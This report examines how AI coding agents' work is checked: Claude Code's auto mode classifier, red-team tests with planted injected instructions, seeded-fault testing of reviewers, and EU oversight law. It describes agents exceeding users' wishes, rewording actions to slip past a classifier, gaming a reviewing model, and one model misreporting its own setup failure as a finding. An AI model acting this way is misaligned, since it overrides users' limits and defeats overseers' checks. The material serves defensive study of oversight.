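### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode replaces permission prompts with a model's decisions. Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. Enterprise customers had to switch it on themselves at first.

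Auto mode checks only some actions. According to Anthropic's engineering post, an agent can read and search files without a check, and it can also edit files inside the project folder, because people can review those edits later. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block them.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, it would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. The second stage rechecks whatever the first flagged, reasoning step by step, which cut false alarms to 0.4%.

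More than twenty default rules describe what to block, such as mass deletion of cloud storage or switching off logs. The classifier also compares each action with what the user asked for. In one incident at Anthropic, a user requested read-only access to billing, and auto mode blocked the agent when it tried to create a role with full administrative control.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. The agent therefore can't influence the classifier by justifying its actions, and instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page don't reach the classifier. When Anthropic included the explanations and results, the classifier performed worse. But without them, if an agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's name or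 made it up.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If nobody is there to ask, it stops. The limit is necessary because every retry is another chance to get past the classifier. If an agent kept rewording a dangerous action and each version had an independent 17% chance of getting through, one would get through before the third block 43% of the time.

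Auto mode also checks handoffs between agents. It can block a task that one agent tries to delegate to another, because the second agent would otherwise treat the first one's instructions as if the user had written them. When the second agent returns its work, the classifier reviews everything it did but can only attach a warning. This return check is not a review checkpoint, because the work continues even after a warning.

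Auto mode would probably never examine the billing agent's yen error, because the faulty line is an edit inside the project folder, and auto mode leaves those edits for a later review.

### How well auto mode works

In Anthropic's tester experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while people blocked 13.6%. Auto mode did equally well in short and long sessions.

Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used only sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from users who had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions and 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval.

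These percentages don't measure the risk of an ordinary session. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the safety systems flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 auto mode sessions. There would be 63 seriously harmful sessions with manual approval and 72 with auto mode, so auto mode would be slightly riskier despite its lower percentage. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may do more work on live systems.

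Anthropic ran some of the tests of its own product and commissioned outside companies to run the rest. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for safety, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Auto mode missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

Another company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts to hijack agents with planted instructions, and none succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded when those models ran without permission checks, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent. The test is better evidence for automated review in OpenAI's Codex, where a reviewing model cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19% to 5.8%. OpenAI has since updated that reviewer.

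In the most realistic test, which is also the smallest, Anthropic collected 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. Auto mode missed 17% of them, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

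Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Why finished work is harder to judge

Most of the evidence that a command is dangerous comes from the command itself. The classifier compares a single action with a list of rules and the user's request, and if it blocks an action by mistake, the agent usually only has to retry.

To judge five hours of billing work, a reviewer has to know what the company needs. The new code omits the rule that adds four missing cents to the December invoice, so no line looks wrong. A developer told Newman and colleagues about an AI-written fix that solved its problem but would have broken the way people nearly always view their mail. The team noticed this only after merging the fix.

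The large field studies did not measure what share of such faults AI code reviewers catch. A study by He and colleagues followed a company where automated reviews overtook human ones while reverts stayed flat, but flat reverts can't show how many faults either kind of review missed. Newman and colleagues collected developers' opinions and cited mixed evidence on whether AI improves the quality and speed of reviews.

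Studies of research proposals come closer to the problem, because a proposal, like a table design, can be well written and still be a bad idea. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers preferred. It used 92 pairs for which researchers had discussed their views, felt confident and given the two proposals clearly different scores. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. Almost all the models were close to the 50% expected from guessing.

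Each model's score is uncertain by about plus or minus ten percentage points. Fable 5 scored higher (69%) on pairs that addressed different research questions. When both proposals addressed the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how well each one answered it. An automated reviewer with the same bias might favour a billing handoff that closely follows the wording of the task over one that points out a problem with the task.

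One reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong objected that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that the models had done little thinking and no web searches. More effort might change both the researchers' and the models' scores. Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, even though both were among the best models on general tests of agents.

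Other results are more favourable. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026), the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. Hall and Myers also mention analyses in which AI showed better judgment about experiments than human experts. In the billing project, a model might similarly be good at checking whether the code implements the table design but worse at noticing that the company needs a different design.

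Models also struggle to judge their own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In an earlier round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), models did worse on tasks that involved judgment than on clearly defined ones. For example, GPT-6 Astra capped the tested models' output at so short a length that 22% of the runs in its experiment produced no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models.

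*rTaste* (2026) had agents propose five small experiments each and compared their forecasts with the results. The forecasts were better than a simple base rate, but the researchers found no evidence that the experiment an agent picked as its best was better than the one it had written first.

A reviewing model's instructions can matter a great deal. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), an older open model, Llama 3.3 70B, judged whether research proposals were sound. With a standard prompt, it caught 5.4% of the proposals that experts considered weak and accepted all the good ones. With a harsher prompt, it caught 55.6% of the weak ones but rejected about a quarter of the good ones. At the same rates, if ten of the billing team's 100 episodes were faulty, the harsher prompt would catch five or six of them and send back 23 sound episodes.

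### When two checks share a blind spot

Suppose two checks each miss 20% of faults. If their mistakes are independent, only 4% of faults get past both (0.2 × 0.2), but if they miss exactly the same faults, 20% do.

Most real cases probably lie in between. Suppose no reviewer can see 15% of the faults, perhaps because none of them knows that yen have no cents, and each reviewer misses a few of the others by chance:

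| Number of checks | Missed if errors are independent | Missed if 15% of faults are invisible to every check | Missed if all errors are shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 15.3% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 15.0% | 20% |

If 15% of faults are invisible to every check, the second check catches nearly all the faults the first missed by chance, and the third adds almost nothing. A team that assumed the checks miss faults independently would expect three checks to miss fewer than one fault in 100, but they would miss 15.

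Anthropic's test allows a rough look at how much people and auto mode share their errors. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed. The other figures follow from the totals:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed. If their errors had been independent of auto mode's, testers would have refused about 16 of the missed commands instead of 6. Some commands probably looked harmless to both. Requiring the testers' approval in addition to auto mode's would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%, mostly because the testers caught so few. A careful engineer who knew the system would presumably raise it more.

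Reviewers make the same errors when they are missing the same knowledge. Developers told Newman and colleagues that AI misses important context more often in old code, both when it writes and when it reviews. If most of the billing system follows an outdated pattern, the agent may copy it and the reviewing model may not flag it.

Sharing the same information has a similar effect. A reviewer that starts from the agent's summary may adopt the agent's assumptions, which is one reason to withhold the agent's explanations, as auto mode does. A reviewer that uses the same model as the agent may also be biased towards that model's work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, who found that more capable models were no less biased in this way and were sometimes more biased.

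Human and AI reviewers don't share all their errors, though. Newman and colleagues cite studies of public projects in which human and AI comments complemented each other. The billing team could make a second check more independent by using a different developer's model, giving it the original request and the old records, and asking a narrow question, such as how many decimal places each currency should have. Both models probably learned from much of the same public text, so the records and the question may matter more than the choice of model.

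### What should stay with a person

People should keep the decisions that depend on what they want, because a model can only infer that. Most of auto mode's misses on real actions were mistakes about consent, and the user could have settled many of them by answering one specific question. In the billing project, someone at the company should also decide whether the new tables suit its plans and make the final decision on going live.

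A person also has to set the limits for the automated reviewer. Users of auto mode can change which outside services it trusts and which actions it blocks. One default rule stops an agent from changing its own permission settings, because otherwise the agent could remove the check.

Automating small decisions can leave people with more large ones to make. Anthropic found that among business customers who adopted auto mode, users of the mode produced about 25% more pull requests. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the increase auto mode caused. If a reviewer was already busy 80% of the time and finished episodes rose by 25%, the reviewer would have no spare time, and delays would keep growing. Any time the reviewer saved by not answering prompts would offset some of this.

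### When a model approves each episode

How far ahead an agent plans depends on whether training rewards it for what happens after the handoff, so replacing the human approver with a model doesn't by itself change that. MONA, the training method that rewards only the current step, can use a model as its overseer.

Automated review could make a short horizon more practical. With half-hour episodes, reviewing the billing project would take 22 hours of a person's time. A model doesn't get tired, so the developer could use much shorter steps, which leave less room for hacks within a single step.

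But the agent still gains by influencing whoever approves its work. Over thousands of training attempts, it may find code or wording that the reviewing model reliably accepts, whether or not the work is good. The same trick might work on a person, but it will work on a fixed model every time.

Training the reviewing model can also bring back the long horizon. In the earlier example of three table designs, the rigged one led to the highest scores in later episodes because a later check always passed. Suppose the developer trains the reviewing model to predict which designs lead to high scores. It may learn to approve the rigged design without anybody understanding why. The agent's reward would still formally end at the handoff, but the reviewing model's approval would reward a hack that takes several episodes. Training the reviewing model on people's judgments of each step would avoid this,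 although it would also teach the model their blind spots.

The reviewing model could also have a long-term goal of its own. If the same model writes and approves all eight billing episodes, it could favour work that helps a later episode towards that goal, even though each agent starts afresh. Auto mode's classifier has less opportunity to do this because it judges single actions and doesn't choose between designs. It may still limit the damage from a long-term plan that eventually requires an action the classifier recognises as dangerous.

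## How can you test whether a checkpoint works?

The most direct way to test a checkpoint is to plant known faults in the work and count how many the reviewers stop. Most teams instead track what their software already records, such as how often reviewers approve, how long they take and how much they write. Each of those figures can change for a good reason or a bad one.

### Why the usual measures mislead

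| What changes | Harmless explanation | Worrying explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers approve more | The agent makes fewer mistakes | They have stopped looking closely |
| Approval comes sooner | Handoffs are clearer, or reviewers know the project better | They skim |
| Approval takes longer | They read more carefully | The work sits unread in a queue |
| Reviewers comment less | There is less to correct | They read less |

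Yu and colleagues timed GitHub reviews from when the pull request opened, so a recorded hour could be an hour of reading, or 59 minutes of waiting and one minute of reading.

Comparing reviews of easy and hard work is more informative. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether reviews take longer when the agent's work is more complex, and whether reviewers ask for more evidence when the stakes rise. If the billing reviewer spends six minutes each on a batch of renamed files and the currency conversion, something is probably wrong. But even an hour-long review can miss an error in the conversion if the reviewer doesn't know that yen have no cents.

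Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such measures become less reliable once people aim for them (Goodhart's law). If a manager rewards reviewers for writing more comments, they can easily add some about spacing.

### Planting faults among real work

A team can test a checkpoint by placing known faults, called seeded faults, among real work and seeing whether reviewers catch them. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers did this for permission prompts. AI companies have also tested their automated monitors this way, but Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that nobody has published such a test of the people who review what the monitors flag. They propose that companies measure the share of seeded faults that get past every layer of review, automated and human.

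In the billing project, someone who doesn't review the work would write the faults to plant and keep a private list of them. The faults are best modeled on mistakes that earlier reviews missed, and some should be omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The other seven were all deletions of information. Human reviewers may have the same weakness, so the team could delete the rule that adds the four missing cents to the December invoice.

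The team should plant faults in randomly chosen handoffs at a known rate, such as one in 20, so that reviewers can't predict which ones contain a fault. It must also make sure that no planted fault reaches customers or the next agent. The safest way is to put the fault in a copy that only the reviewer sees, and have a program restore the original as soon as the reviewer decides. If a person has to remember which handoffs were altered, a planted fault will sooner or later get through. The team should tell the reviewer the result right after the decision.

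A rejection should count as a catch only if the reviewer names the planted defect. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes a test of AI reviewers that applied this rule. A language model compared the stated reason for each rejection with the planted defect. The test also included 69 sound changes, without which a reviewer who rejected everything would have seemed perfect. Depending on the model, the AI reviewers caught 31 to 46 of the 47 defects that reached them and wrongly rejected 0 to 40 of the sound changes.

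The measured catch rate also depends on where the faults enter. Suppose the billing team plants 40 faults before an automated review, which stops 20, and the person then stops 10 of the remaining 20. The whole system has caught 75% of the faults, but the person has caught only 50% of those that reached them. Planting faults after the automated review would test the person alone, but those faults may be easier to catch than the ones that usually reach a person.

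For larger decisions, such as whether to go live, Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting flawed recommendations and counting how often people override them. They cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent had secretly been assigned to favour. That figure alone doesn't show how often people would have chosen the same option anyway.

If an agent's developer uses reviewers' decisions as training data, the team should remove the seeded handoffs first. Otherwise, training would penalise the agent for a fault that a person planted.

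### How airports do it

Airport security officers hardly ever see a real bomb, so many airports use threat image projection. The software adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, and records whether the officer reports it. Officers therefore see images of threats more often and get regular feedback. At many airports, EU rules require officers who find too few projected threats to take extra training and pass a test before they return to screening.

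Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, studied one European airport where officers found 88% of the threats that software projected into X-ray images. They asked 51 officers to judge 600 of these images, and the officers rated 34% of them unrealistic. The share was 65% for images of loose items in a tray and 8% for images of bags. In some unrealistic images, the software had put the threat in an impossible position, such as passing through the heel of a shoe. In others, the threat lay where no attacker would leave it, such as a gun on top of a small purse.

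Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the 88% probably overstates how many real threats officers would find. They are more confident in comparisons between officers, because officers who find more projected threats also do better on a separate certification test. Their study was about realism, so it can't show whether projection makes officers better at finding real weapons.

Unrealistic images could also teach officers to look for signs of editing instead of weapons. Similarly, a code reviewer could learn to look for odd formatting instead of faults if the planted lines were formatted differently from the agent's own. Riz à Porta and colleagues still advise airports to put some threats among loose items, since officers might otherwise pay less attention to trays. For the same reason, the billing team should plant a few faults in the dull parts of a handoff.

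### What 40 seeded faults can tell you

Suppose reviewers catch 30 of 40 seeded faults, or 75%. Another 40 faults would probably give a somewhat different figure, so the team needs to know which catch rates fit the result. One standard method, the Wilson interval, calculates the range as

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the share caught, n is the number of seeded faults and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 30 out of 40, the range is about 60% to 86%.

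The team can use the catch rate to estimate how much faulty work gets through. Suppose 5% of handoffs contain a real fault and reviewers never send back sound work. Of 1,000 handoffs, 50 are faulty, and at a 75% catch rate reviewers stop 37.5 of these on average. They approve the other 962.5, of which 12.5 are faulty, so about 1.3% of approved work is faulty. Across the catch rate's whole interval, this share ranges from 0.7% to 2.1%.

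A smaller test reveals very little:

| Seeded faults | Caught | 95% interval for the catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 38% to 96% |
| 10 | 8 | 49% to 94% |
| 40 | 30 | 60% to 86% |
| 160 | 120 | 68% to 81% |

A reviewer who catches half of all faults would still catch at least four in a test of five about 20% of the time. Even a perfect score on ten faults is compatible with a true catch rate of 72%.

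The billing project has only eight handoffs, so the company would have to combine results from many projects. If one handoff in 20 contains a planted fault, a reviewer who handles eight handoffs a day would need 100 working days to see 40 planted faults. Five reviewers together would see that many in 20 working days, but their combined result could hide one reviewer who misses nearly everything.

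A test with forty faults is precise enough for some decisions. In the earlier calculation, a catch rate of 75% gives a best episode length of 3.9 hours, and the ends of the interval give 3.3 and 4.3 hours. The team would choose much the same schedule anywhere in that range.

Forty seeded faults are barely enough to detect reviewer fatigue. Suppose reviewers catch 18 of the 20 faults in the first half of their queue and 12 of the 20 in the second half. If position made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear about 6% of the time. The team should record the position of every seeded fault from the start so that it can combine several months of results.

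### What the test costs and what it can't measure

The catch rate for seeded faults matches the catch rate for real faults only if the two kinds are equally hard to find. Suppose 20 of the 40 seeded faults were easy and 20 were hard, and reviewers caught 19 of the easy ones and 11 of the hard ones. If 80% of real faults are hard, reviewers catch only 63% of real faults, and 1.9% of approved work is faulty. Litvak says nobody knows how the planted errors in the psychology papers compare with the errors in real papers, and a software team doesn't know how its seeded faults compare with real ones either.

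A team can plant only the faults it has thought of. If everyone at the billing company believes that yen have cents, nobody will plant the yen error. The team can add each newly discovered failure to its set of planted faults, but the set will always lag behind new kinds of failure. It can also plant faults that span several episodes, for example by keeping closed accounts in the second handoff and adding a search tool that reaches them in the sixth. Such faults take longer to prepare, and each gives only one result.

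Seeded faults also use up attention. In Turan's model, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 who sees 40 actions a day is 94% reliable on average. Adding two seeded actions at the start of the day would reduce this to 92% for the real actions. Seeding a fault inside an existing handoff adds no extra review, but the reviewer still spends time describing the fault. The reviewer may also stop looking for real faults after finding the seeded one, so the team should ask them to continue with the rest of the handoff.

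Seeding also makes faults more common, which tends to make people better at finding them. If 5% of handoffs have a real fault and the team plants faults in another 5%, reviewers encounter faults about twice as often. Pistillo and colleagues warn that such tests plausibly overstate detection in ordinary work, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. This overstatement matters less if the seeding never stops and reviewers can't tell planted faults from real ones, because their extra care then also protects the real work. A team that stops seeding after a month shouldn't expect the same catch rate afterwards.

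Secret tests can damage trust, so reviewers should know that the team plants faults, but not where. Mitchell and colleagues call this kind of monitoring a form of workplace surveillance and warn that companies may reuse the data to evaluate staff. They suggest that a missed fault should lead to a break, a change of task or retraining. If reviewers expect punishment for every miss, they may reject sound work to be safe. The team would notice this only if it also counted wrongful rejections.

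### Other ways to check

A second person can review a sample of handoffs without knowing what the first person decided. This tests reviewers on real faults, including ones that nobody thought to plant. If the first reviewer finds A faults, the second finds B, and both find C of them, the estimated total is

A × B / C

Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by catching and marking some animals and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Suppose two reviewers check the same 100 handoffs and each finds four faults, three of which both found. The estimated total is 5.3 faults. Together they found five, so there is perhaps a one in three chance that another remains. The first reviewer caught three of the four faults that the second found, which again suggests a catch rate of 75%, but the interval runs from 30% to 95%. At half an hour per review, the second look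 takes 50 hours. If the reviewers share a blind spot, they will agree too often and the estimated total will be too low.

Yu and colleagues suggest flagging long runs of approvals for a second inspection. A long run is only weak evidence of carelessness, because if 5% of handoffs have faults, a reviewer who catches 75% of them still has a 15% chance of approving any given 50 handoffs in a row. Only five of the 400 reviewers in Yu and colleagues' study approved every time, so checking only for reviewers who never object would miss most of any decline in attention. Long runs are more useful for choosing which handoffs to give to a second reviewer.

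Teams can also trace later failures to the reviews where they were missed. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record, for a random sample of outputs, what kind of human review each received, how much AI helped with it, and when any faults were found. If reviewers found 30 faults in a year and customers found six more, review seems to have caught 83%. But if another 12 faults haven't surfaced yet, the true figure is 63%. This method therefore gives an upper limit on the share of faults that review caught, and the limit falls as delayed audits find more.

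Finally, the team should check whether a rejection changes anything. It can check its last ten rejections to see whether the next episode waited, whether the agent corrected the fault, and whether somebody resubmitted the same work to a more lenient reviewer. If there are no recent rejections, a reviewer can reject a practice handoff to see whether the next episode starts anyway.

Speed also matters when an agent keeps working during the review. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run didn't end for another 2.5 hours. A company that measured only the time until the review began would have recorded a fast response and missed those 2.5 hours.

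### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. For remote biometric identification, like matching faces from a distance, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

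These rules don't apply yet. National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for many stand-alone systems, including ones used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2028 as the start date for AI built into regulated products. An agent that moves billing records probably isn't a high-risk system, so the billing company may never have to comply with Article 14.

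The article doesn't set a minimum catch rate or say how to prove that oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two approaches. An auditor could use a checklist covering, for example, whether the system has a stop button and whether staff have been trained. This costs little, but a company could pass even if its reviewers catch almost nothing. Or the auditor could test whether people notice and correct wrong outputs, for example with seeded faults. That takes expertise and money, the results may not carry over to other settings, and it is unclear how often to repeat the test after the system or staff change.

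Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist and adding tests where it leaves doubt. They warn that without testable standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant. As of October 2026, European standards bodies had published only one of the standards meant to support the Act, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

In *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025), Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier question whether the Act puts responsibility in the right place. They argue that its focus on the companies that provide AI systems neglects design and context as causes of automation bias. They also point out that a duty to enable awareness of this bias is hard to enforce. A reviewer can understand automation bias and still approve the wrong yen totals when 20 other handoffs are waiting.

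Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) criticizes the many policies that let governments use algorithms on the condition that a person oversees the decision. Green argues that if people can't oversee algorithms as intended, these policies reduce scrutiny of the algorithms without solving the underlying problems. Checkpoints could have the same effect if a company skipped its own tests because a reviewer had signed off. However, Green wrote about government decisions. A code reviewer can often run the code to see whether it works, while an official usually can't test a prediction about a person that way.

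In a 2026 book chapter, Leiden University legal scholar Melanie Fink judges oversight by the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment. The university's *Human in the loop* (2026) summarises the chapter and a podcast in which Fink describes officials who are formally responsible for decisions but lack the time or knowledge to influence them. She says this sets people up for failure, and that having a human in the loop does not justify weakening other safeguards.

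Fink wants to keep people involved in these decisions. Fink argues that people are poor at checking an algorithm's output for accuracy but can give those affected a fair hearing. Oversight works best when its goals are clear in advance and the tasks suit people's abilities. In the billing project, a script could compare the totals, and a person could listen to customers who dispute their bills.
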